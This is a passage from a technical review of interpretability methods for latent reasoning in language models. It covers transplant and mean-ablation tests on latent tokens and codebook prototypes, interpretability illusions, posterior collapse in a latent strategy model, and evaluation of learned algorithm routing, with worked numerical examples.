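1. Choose problems that the model can solve correctly by either method when told which to use. A wrong answer after the transplant is then more likely to be a sign of damage than of inability.
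2. Run the sum from 1 to 100 up to the point where the solution begins, and put prototype 37 in place of prototype 12. Leave the prompt and everything else unchanged.
3. Let the model finish. Have someone who doesn't know which version they are reading label the strategy, and check the total separately.

The possible roles of prototype 37 lead to different predictions:

| Role of prototype 37 | What the model should write | Total |
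|---|---|---|
| Used, as the strategy "pairing" | Pairs of 101 | 5,050 |
| Unused | Running totals, as before | 5,050 |
| Used, but it holds the other problem's numbers | Pairs of 30, with 15 left over | 105 |
| Used, but for something else | Running totals with errors, or garbled text | Often wrong |

The answer is 5,050 in both of the first two rows, so the researcher has to look at the method to tell them apart. The researcher also needs two controls. One transplants a random prototype matched for length and frequency, and the other transplants prototype 12 from a different term-by-term solution, which should change nothing. Suppose the model switches to pairing and gets the right total on 120 of 200 problems after the real transplant, and on 10 of 200 after a random one. The content of prototype 37 then accounts for a difference of 55 percentage points. The reverse transplant, from term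 by term into pairing, should make the model switch to adding term by term.

A version of this test would be easy to run on CIRF, which writes a label before each result. In the problem about three baskets of peaches, the model might write "add", 10, "multiply", 30. A researcher could force the first label to be "multiply". If the label guides the calculation, the next number should be 12 or 18, the total for one colour, and the model should still reach 30 by adding the two colours. If the model writes 10 anyway, the label had little influence on that step.

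### Backup, unfamiliar states and dormant pathways

A model can use a prototype even if removing it has no effect. If two prototypes both carry the strategy and either is enough, only removing both will change the model's behavior. Such redundancy may be why changing a single layer had so little effect in Tamkin and colleagues' state-machine model.

Cho and colleagues looked for this kind of redundancy by removing a word's feature and checking whether the word kept roughly the same rank among the model's predictions. It did for 96% to 98% of features in SAEs from the LlamaScope collection. For SAEs from GemmaScope, the figure was 62% to 71% on two models and 91% on a third. Cho and colleagues interpret a high figure as a sign that other features compensate. But they read the prediction from the same layer where they removed the feature, before later layers could respond. A word would also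 keep its rank if its feature had contributed almost nothing, so this test can't distinguish features that have backups from features that don't matter. Removing features in groups would distinguish them better.

When Cho and colleagues compared SAEs on the same language model, a feature for a given word mattered more in one SAE than in another. A prototype's causal role therefore depends partly on how researchers trained the codebook, and a result for one codebook needs to be repeated with another.

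Positive results can also mislead, because the altered hidden state may be unlike anything the later layers received in training. The average prototype in the table above, (0.67, 1), is more than one unit away from all three real prototypes. If the model fails on such a vector, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of a strategy. Real prototypes are safer substitutes than zeros or averages, but a pairing prototype in the middle of a geometry proof may still disrupt the model's output, regardless of what that prototype normally does.

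*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a third difficulty, which is harder to see because the intervention produces exactly the predicted change. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and is (1, 0, 1) for pairing and (−1, 0, −1) for term by term. The output is the third number plus twice the second, and a positive result means pairing. In normal use the second number is always 0, so only the third affects the output. The first number matches the strategy perfectly but has no effect on the output.

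Now a researcher takes the direction (1, 1, 0) to be the strategy. Before the transplant, the term-by-term state has an average of −0.5 over the first two numbers, and the pairing state has 0.5. Giving the first state the second state's value along this direction adds 1 to both numbers:

| Change to the term-by-term state | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1, term by term |
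| Transplant along (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 1, pairing |
| Transplant the first number only | (1, 0, −1) | −1, term by term |
| Transplant the second number only | (−1, 0, −1) | −1, term by term |
| Transplant the third number only | (−1, 0, 1) | 1, pairing |

Transplanting along (1, 1, 0) switches the strategy perfectly, but it does so by turning on a normally dormant pathway. The direction combines a number that carries the information but does not affect the output with a number that can change the output but normally stays constant. Transplanting either number alone has no effect. Removing a direction can mislead in the same way, because removing (1, 1, 0) from the term-by-term state changes the output from −1 to 0.

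Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that sensible explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and they attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection matters because a real cause can be spread over several numbers that must all change together, so transplanting them separately would fail even though the explanation is right. In the example above, however, the second number plays no part in the model's normal behaviour, so a researcher who finds a state like (0, 1, −1) should check whether the model ever produces one by itself.

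If a codebook is part of the model and a layer can pass on only one prototype at a time, swapping one entry for another gives later layers a vector they were trained to process. The experiments of Kayan and Zhang and of Yu and colleagues instead add or remove directions found after training, which carries a greater risk of giving later layers a hidden state unlike those in training.

### When latent tokens turn out to be unnecessary

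Most of the direct evidence on whether models use their latent reasoning steps comes from Coconut and CODI, two systems that have no codebook and reason in latent tokens. Instead of writing a word, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, usually six times, and then writes the answer. Both systems learn this from written solutions. Coconut gradually replaces the written steps with latent tokens, while CODI trains the model to match a hidden state of a version that reasons in text. Because latent tokens can vary continuously, findings about them may not apply to prototypes, but the same tests can be used on both.

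In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied both systems to GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion). They used grade-school arithmetic and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A typical puzzle lists made-up facts such as "every wumpus is a zhorpus" and asks which category Tom belongs to.

The first test stopped the latent reasoning early and measured how much of it the model needed before settling on its usual answer. The second test replaced every latent token with its average over many problems, which kept the number of tokens the same but removed the information specific to each problem.

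| System and model | Latent reasoning needed, arithmetic | Latent reasoning needed, ProsQA | Accuracy change with average tokens, arithmetic | Accuracy change with average tokens, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | 0.0% | −26.0 points | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | 4.0% | −31.5 points | +0.2 |
| Coconut, Llama | 22.5% | 0.0% | −5.8 points | 0.0 |
| CODI, Llama | 37.7% | 0.7% | −25.0 points | 0.0 |

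Results on PrOntoQA were nearly the same as on ProsQA, so the models almost always give the same answer on these logic puzzles with or without latent reasoning. By comparison, a GPT-2 model that reasons in text needed 98% of its written steps on ProsQA.

Yet Coconut seems to help on ProsQA. GPT-2 scores 98.0% with it and 76.0% when trained only to answer directly. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer directly, reason in text, or use latent tokens. Their GPT-2 version with Coconut scored 94.2% on ProsQA both with latent tokens and without them. The benefit therefore probably came from seeing written solutions in training. Comparing a single model with and without its thinking tokens would be a fairer test of Zheng and colleagues' codebook system too.

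Part of the accuracy lost on arithmetic with average tokens may come from unfamiliar states, so the loss is weaker evidence of use than it looks. CODI on GPT-2 falls from 42.2% to about 10.7%, below the 16.8% of a model trained to answer directly. If the average tokens only removed information, CODI should be able to do at least as well as the direct-answer model, unless it never learned to answer without that information.

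### Readable calculations in the latent tokens

Latent tokens seem to matter for arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to interpret them on arithmetic problems. They converted each latent token into the ten words or numbers it most resembles in the model's vocabulary, then searched these for the intermediate results of a known solution. Allowing numbers from the question as inputs to each step, they found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the system and model, and in 24% to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. When they searched for solutions to other problems, they found them only 2% to 8% of the time, even taking the best of five, so the method doesn't find just any solution.

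Dilgren and Wiegreffe then developed a way to find solutions without knowing them in advance. The method picks a calculation that a latent token might hold, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the token changes to the new result. For Coconut on GPT-2, this confirmed every step in 67% of correct answers when all three checks per step had to succeed, and in 93% when one was enough. The test improves on reading the tokens alone because it shows that the latent token depends on the question, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the latent token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the solutions they found.

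They build on an earlier study that tested that second link by patching CODI on Llama-3.2-1B. Patching means overwriting part of a model's hidden state with a state from another input. In one problem, a team has 3 members and recruits 5, then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The third latent token held the 8 and the fifth held the 16.

Overwriting either token with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged, but an average from problems with a different result lowered it. The researchers also predicted the new answer in each case. For example, if a token for 20 replaces the token for 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than it did after a random replacement, though still in a limited share of cases. This transplant test belongs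 in the row of the table of predictions for pairing where the transplanted vector holds another problem's numbers. It shows that the tokens carry numbers that affect the answer, but not that any token stands for a strategy.

### How both findings can be right

Differences in the tasks explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about whether latent tokens matter. The patching study used three-step arithmetic problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's strongest negative results come from logic puzzles, and they also found that removing problem-specific information from the latent tokens hurts performance on arithmetic.

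*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between arithmetic and everyday questions by replacing one latent token at a time with zeros in Coconut and CODI. This changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models on GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10% on CommonsenseQA. Some of the gap may come from the format, since a disrupted model can give any number as an arithmetic answer but has only a few options in a multiple-choice question. Middle tokens were often the most sensitive, which is consistent with only some tokens holding important results.

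A model can also use a token that it doesn't strictly need. In the patching study, the model could work out some intermediate results and answers from the question alone. If it computes 16 directly from the question and also stores 16 in the fifth latent token, removing the token might leave the answer at 24, which would show that the token isn't necessary. Changing the stored value to 20 could still pull some answers towards 28, which would show that the model uses the token.

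A further experiment in the patching study supports this. The researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging its hidden states over many versions of the question, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent tokens brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Tokens from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well. So the stored results are sometimes enough to produce the right answer.

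When a single model could answer either directly or with latent tokens, the patching study found that CODI's latent tokens raised arithmetic accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe followed the same method but found a loss of 2.4 points, or about 32 of 1,319 problems. With GPT-2, they found a gain of 5.9 points. The benefit of latent tokens on arithmetic is evidently small and varies between training runs, even if the model uses what they store.

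### Swapped tokens and steered tokens

In larger models, latent tokens often seem to have little influence. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%, whereas swapping Coconut's latent tokens changed it by at most 3.4 percentage points.

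Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens are placeholders. But they trained the models to reason on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that small models don't need latent tokens, so the models may never have learned to store anything useful in them. Exchanging the tokens still changed 8% to 23% of individual answers, so they had some effect. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because written reasoning often includes the conclusion, which a model can copy.

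Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar interventions. They describe latent tokens in Coconut and CODI as reasoning plans that one can move between problems. Their own figures make this hard to accept:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete all latent tokens | 10.7% |
| Transplant all latent tokens from another problem | 2.5% |
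| Rotate one early token towards a vector that supports an answer | 21.5% |
| Shift one early token to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Replacing a problem's latent tokens with those from another problem changed even fewer answers than removing them. If the tokens contained a plan that the model follows, a plan from the wrong problem should have done a lot of harm. The claim that plans transfer between problems rests on another measure, in which 48.3% of transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer. If the rest moved it away from that answer, 48.3% is about what we would expect by chance.

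The edits to a single token changed twice as many answers as deleting everything, but Chang, Bai and colleagues chose those edits for their effect on the answer. Almost any part of a network that connects to the output will change the answer if someone pushes it in the right direction. Such an edit shows that the token can influence the answer, possibly through a pathway that is normally inactive. It doesn't show what the token contributes when the model runs unedited, and the same goes for steering with a prototype.

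For codebooks, replacing tokens with their averages is probably the best first test, because it is easy to run and doesn't require names for the prototypes. In Zheng and colleagues' system, a researcher would average each thinking token over many problems and use those averages for every problem. If the printed formula is complete, accuracy can't change, because every problem already receives the same tokens. If accuracy falls, the tokens carry information specific to each problem, and transplanting them between two solutions that differ only in strategy could begin to show what that information is.

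## Can strategies be recovered when the right answer is known?

When a search for strategies in a language model fails, the method may have missed them or the model may never have had any. Altabaa and Lafferty avoid this ambiguity by training a model on solutions generated with known strategies, then looking for a hidden variable that distinguishes those strategies. They withhold the strategy labels from training and use them only to check the result.

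The hidden variable, or latent, is a continuous vector of 64 numbers. The system has no codebook, so its results apply to prototypes only by analogy. But the main difficulty is the same for a continuous latent and for prototypes, since a pretrained model can ignore either one.

### Six tasks with three strategies each

| Task | Example problem | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a list | 3, 7, 2, 8 | left to right; right to left; in pairs |
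| Sorting | 5, 2, 8, 1, 4 | bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Finding a path on a 6 × 6 grid | (0, 0) to (2, 3) | right first; down first; alternating |
| Solving a linear equation | 3x + 6 = 21 | subtract, then divide; divide, then subtract; inverse operations |
| Converting to another base | 45 in base 4 | repeated division; via binary; decomposition into powers |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 348 + 274 | carrying from right to left; partial sums from left to right; rounding |

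For the list 3, 7, 2, 8, the left-to-right solution is "3+7=10; 10+2=12; 12+8=20", and the solution in pairs is "3+7=10; 2+8=10; 10+10=20". A program picks a task, a problem and one of the three strategies at random, then writes the solution.

Every problem can therefore be paired with every strategy, as in a crossed design, so a problem's subject and difficulty don't predict its strategy. The wording does, because the program writes each strategy in one fixed format. In base conversion, for example, the steps of repeated division begin with "DIV" and the steps of decomposition begin with "TERM". The benchmark can't distinguish a latent that represents the method from one that represents the first word of each step.

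### A router, a generator and a posterior

Altabaa and Lafferty first fit a base model to these solutions. They start from Qwen2.5, an open model, in versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and use randomly initialised models for further diagnostic runs. They then freeze the base model, let it write new solutions, and train three components on those:

- The router reads the problem $x$ and outputs a distribution $r(z \mid x)$ over values of the latent $z$.
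- The generator receives one of these values as an extra token and writes the solution $y$, with probability $g(y \mid x, z)$.
- The posterior reads the problem together with the finished solution and infers which latent values fit, $q(z \mid x, y)$. The system needs it only in training.

All three start from the base model's weights and learn through LoRA adapters and a few small added layers. Together, the router and the generator should produce the same mixture of solutions as the base model, but with a separate range of latent values for each strategy.

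### Why ordinary training leaves the latent unused

The standard training objective for such a system, the conditional ELBO, amounts to minimising

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[-\log g(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, r(z \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which falls when the latent helps predict the solution. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the posterior's distribution is from the router's. It penalizes any information in the latent about the solution that the problem alone doesn't provide.

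Suppose the base model adds a list from left to right half the time and in pairs half the time, and everything else in the solution is predictable. Using natural logarithms, the costs are:

| | Latent ignored | Latent selects the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 0.69 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.69 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The latent saves exactly as much as it costs, so training has no reason to use it. Altabaa and Lafferty show that this holds generally by rewriting the objective as

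$$J = -\log p(y \mid x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, p(z \mid x, y)\big),$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the router and generator produce together. The base model wrote the training solutions, so on average no other model can make the first term smaller than the base model does. If the generator ignores the latent, the finished solution provides no information about $z$, so the posterior can simply copy the router and the second term is zero. A system that ignores its latent is therefore already optimal. Because the generator starts as a copy of the base model, training also begins close to that point.

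Researchers call this failure posterior collapse. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) traces it to early work on text, where flexible generators often did not use their latents. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) lists the two usual explanations, the KL term and a generator powerful enough to model the data without the latent. The example above has both. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that collapse occurs exactly when the latent is non-identifiable, meaning that all its values predict the data equally well.

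Earlier remedies ensure that the latent carries some information. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019), for instance, doesn't weaken the generator but restricts the distributions so that the posterior can't collapse. A latent can carry information without representing a strategy, so Altabaa and Lafferty also try to influence what the information is about.

### Giving more weight to the tokens where solutions branch

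Their remedy relies on surprisal, which is high when a model gave the actual next token a low probability. For each token $y_t$ they compute the base model's surprisal, $b_t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The tokens where one strategy departs from another should have high surprisal, because the base model can't know which strategy comes next. After that, the text already written mostly determines the rest. The new reconstruction term is

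$$R = \frac{1}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \big(-\log g(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)\Big], \qquad a_t = \frac{\alpha}{T} + (1 - \alpha)\, w_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $w_t$ is proportional to $b_t^\gamma$, and $c$ is the base model's average surprisal per token. The weights are scaled so that $R$ averages 1 when the latent is unused. Training minimises $R$ plus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

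Take the solution "3+7=10; 2+8=10; 10+10=20" and count every number and symbol as a token, which makes 17. The solution branches at the seventh token, where "2" begins the second pair and "10" would have continued from left to right. Suppose the base model gives this token a probability of 50% and each of the others 99%, so the surprisals are 0.69 and 0.01. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weighting has the following effect:

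| Weighting | Branching token's share of the weight | Branching token's share of $R$ when the latent is unused |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6% | 81% |
| By surprisal | 81% | 99.7% |
| By inverse surprisal | 0.1% | 6% |

A latent that identified the strategy would remove the branching token's share of $R$ and add $0.69\beta$ in KL divergence, or 0.069 at $\beta = 0.1$. This would reduce $R$ by 0.81 under equal weighting and by almost 1 under surprisal weighting, so using the latent is worthwhile in both cases. Under inverse weighting, it would reduce $R$ by only 0.059, which is less than the added KL term, so the best solution is still to ignore the latent.

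In this example, dividing by $c$ matters more than the weights do. Without that division, the average loss per token would fall by only 0.041, which is too little to offset the penalty. However, dividing by a constant has the same effect on the optimum as lowering $\beta$. Since $c$ is about 0.05, $\beta = 0.01$ with the division corresponds to $\beta = 0.0005$ without it. Altabaa and Lafferty tried $\beta$ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in their diagnostic runs, and standard training did poorly at all three. If their baseline averages its loss over tokens, a fair comparison would also need much smaller values of $\beta$.

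The weights could matter more in solutions with many slightly uncertain tokens, but surprisal doesn't distinguish a choice of strategy from a choice of words. If the program had also picked "so" or "hence" at random in each solution, that word would have a surprisal of 0.69 too and get the same weight as the branching token.

### What the experiments found

Before training the latent, Altabaa and Lafferty checked whether the base model's hidden states contained the strategy. Linear probes could identify it in all six tasks, especially at positions where the steps differ between strategies. By then the strategy is already evident from the solution, so the probes may only be detecting what has been written so far. The probes couldn't have found an earlier plan suited to the problem, because the program assigned strategies at random.

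The main comparison uses two scores. Distributional Fidelity is the share of generated solutions that are valid for the task. Strategy Alignment measures whether a latent value selects the same strategy on different problems. The results were similar for the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models:

| Training objective | Distributional Fidelity | Strategy Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ELBO | preserved | low |
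| Surprisal-weighted objective | preserved | high |
| Weighted by inverse surprisal | not the point of the comparison | weaker than with surprisal weighting |

The inverse weighting is a useful control because it also weights tokens unequally and keeps the same overall scale. Its weaker alignment suggests that alignment depends on the branching tokens, as expected from the worked example.

Across all the objectives, runs with a lower surprisal-weighted reconstruction loss also had higher alignment. Altabaa and Lafferty tried several values of $\beta$ and report the best run for each method. Someone without strategy labels could not choose a run that way, but might be able to use the loss, which requires no labels. On ordinary text, though, a low loss could equally mean that the latent predicts the wording well.

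It is also unclear how much the results vary from run to run. The 504 diagnostic runs cover seven task settings, twelve objectives, three values of $\beta$ and two training schedules. That makes 504 combinations, or one run each, so there are no repeats with different seeds.

### Reusing one latent value on two problems

The alignment score is called Analogical Consistency, and works like this:

1. Give the router a problem, such as adding 3, 7, 2 and 8, and draw a latent value.
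2. Let the generator solve the problem with that value.
3. Use the same value on another problem from the same task, such as adding 5, 1, 4 and 6.
4. Check whether both solutions use the same strategy.

The score is the share of matching pairs, so it tests whether a latent value keeps the same meaning across problems.

Two solutions can also match by chance. If the generator ignores the latent and uses strategy $s$ with frequency $p_s$, the expected score is

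$$\sum_s p_s^2.$$

The score expected by chance is 0.50 for two equally common strategies but 0.82 for a 90/10 split. A score of 0.80 could therefore be strong evidence in one dataset and no evidence in another. Decoding can also inflate the score, because a generator that always writes its most probable token, and so always uses the most common strategy, scores 1 without using the latent.

Altabaa and Lafferty report the raw share of matches and don't state a chance level. The benchmark has three equally common strategies per task, so chance should be about 0.33 if the trained system keeps that mixture. Distributional Fidelity doesn't measure whether it does, because it counts valid solutions regardless of strategy. A system that always added from left to right would get perfect scores on both measures.

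Such a complete failure is unlikely here. The training solutions contain all three strategies, so a system that produced only one would predict the others badly. The runs with high alignment were also the ones with low reconstruction loss. A partial shift is harder to rule out. For example, an 80/10/10 mixture would raise the chance level to 0.66.

An easy control would be to draw a fresh latent value for the second problem and see how much the score falls:

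| What the system does | Score with the same latent value | Score with a fresh latent value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the latent and mixes three strategies equally | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Uses the latent to select a strategy consistently | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Always uses the same strategy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uses the latent, but its meaning changes at random between problems | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Only consistent selection produces a gap. A researcher could run the same test on a codebook by forcing one prototype on two problems and comparing the result with forcing two independently drawn prototypes. The problems should also be new to the model. Base conversion has only 1,020 possible problems here, so the latents would be worth testing on larger numbers than those in training.

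### One region, several strategies

When Altabaa and Lafferty trained a single system on all six tasks, its latents formed regions that corresponded to strategies, but the meaning of a region depended on the task. A region might stand for "in pairs" when the model adds a list and for "merge sort" when it sorts one. With all the tasks pooled, a linear classifier couldn't tell the strategies apart using the latent alone, but it could when it was also given the task.

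The generator receives the problem, which already specifies whether to add or sort, so the latent doesn't need to repeat that information. Three regions are therefore enough for all 18 strategies, and the objective doesn't reward using separate regions.

If a codebook behaved the same way, its prototypes would be task-specific, and a name based only on sums would be wrong for sorting. This is a particular concern for systems that share one codebook between mathematics and programming, such as Zheng and colleagues'. A prototype could also pass a test for strategy-alignment within every task but fail it on data pooled across tasks.

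The finding leaves open whether related strategies ever share a region because of their meaning. For example, working from left to right is a strategy both for adding a list and for adding three-digit numbers. Analogical Consistency always takes both problems from the same task, so it can't detect a link between strategies in different tasks. Using a latent value from one of these tasks on the other would test for that link directly.

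### When wording would win

The theoretical part of the paper explains what the latent should come to represent. Unlike the experiments, it assumes a finite list of latent values, which makes it closer to a codebook. It covers the objective without surprisal weights and writes the expected loss as

$$H(Y \mid X) - (1 - \beta)\, I(Y; Z \mid X) + \text{mismatch} + \lambda C.$$

The first term is the base model's own uncertainty about the solution, which training can't change. $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ is how much the latent reveals about the solution beyond what the problem does. The mismatch is the loss added by an imperfect router or generator, and $C$ is the complexity of the system. At $\beta = 1$ the information term disappears, which matches the tie between using and ignoring the latent. Below 1, information of any kind about the solution lowers the loss.

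Suppose a dataset has two equally common strategies, which carry 0.69 nats of information, and four equally common page layouts, which carry 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, a latent for strategy lowers the loss by 0.62 and a latent for layout lowers it by 1.25. Strategy and layout would tie if the latent had only two values, but with four, layout gives the lower loss unless it adds at least 0.62 more in mismatch and complexity. Altabaa and Lafferty make the same point with solution length and formatting markers. Their benchmark avoids this competition because each strategy has a single format, so the experiments don't show what would happen on ordinary text.

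A latent whose meaning changes from problem to problem carries exactly as much information as one with a consistent meaning, so only a difference in mismatch or complexity can favour consistency. It may be simpler for a network to learn one meaning than a new one for every problem, which would explain the high Analogical Consistency within tasks. Between tasks, the generator can easily switch meanings based on the problem.

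Under the main theorem, the best solution will be close to the correct strategies if those strategies score better than every substantially different use of the latent. This is nearly true by definition. The difficult part is showing that real strategies meet this condition and that training reaches the best solution. Altabaa and Lafferty call their analysis preliminary.

The closest parallel for a system with discrete latents is *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025), which trains a language model with random latent variables by a similar variational procedure. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Free Transformer introduces a new approach to LLM decision making*, the model can pick from over 65,000 hidden states, and a control limits how much information they carry. A choice among that many states can convey about 16 bits, while a choice among three strategies needs only 1.6, so the states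 could also encode wording and content. Fleuret reports substantial improvements on downstream tasks, but we can't tell from better scores what the states represent.

### Choosing a method that suits the problem

Altabaa and Lafferty assign strategies at random, so their router never has to choose the one that suits a problem. Zhang and Ma (2026) test that choice in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, also without giving the model any labels. They train models with 44 to 612 million parameters from scratch on small prediction problems, in which the model sees some input-output pairs and must predict the output for a new input.

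Four standard statistical methods suit different kinds of data. Ridge regression suits cases where many inputs matter a little, lasso suits cases where only a few matter, Huber regression copes with outliers, and nearest neighbours suits local patterns. Zhang and Ma infer the model's method from whichever of the four gives the closest answer to the model's own. They then measure how often this agrees with the best method for the data, using a score called route F1:

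| System | Prediction error | Route F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed blend of the four methods | 0.219 | 59.7 |
| Transformer, 89 million parameters | 0.214 | 63.2 |
| Blend that adapts to each problem | 0.184 | 72.8 |
| Transformer, 167 million parameters | 0.182 | 77.6 |
| Transformer, 306 million parameters | 0.167 | 84.1 |

The score rises as the error falls, so a high score may not show that a model uses the best method. The best method usually gives the answer nearest the truth, so any accurate model's answer will tend to be closest to that method's, however the model reached it. Still, the 167-million-parameter transformer scores almost five points higher than the adaptive blend at nearly the same error, so accuracy may not fully explain the scores.

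Zhang and Ma also replaced part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from a problem that suits another method. In the 306-million-parameter model, the resulting answer was closest to the other method's answer in 73.8% of eligible cases, and answers kept 96.7% of their original quality. Random replacements produced the intended switch much less often.

This is direct evidence that the replaced part affects the output, but the small loss of quality is puzzling. A real switch to an unsuitable method should make predictions noticeably worse, because using any one method throughout gives an average error of at least 0.239, compared with 0.150 for choosing the best method each time. Many of the switches may therefore be small shifts between methods that give similar answers. Zhang and Ma call their measure a behavioural proxy and limit their conclusions to models trained on this benchmark.
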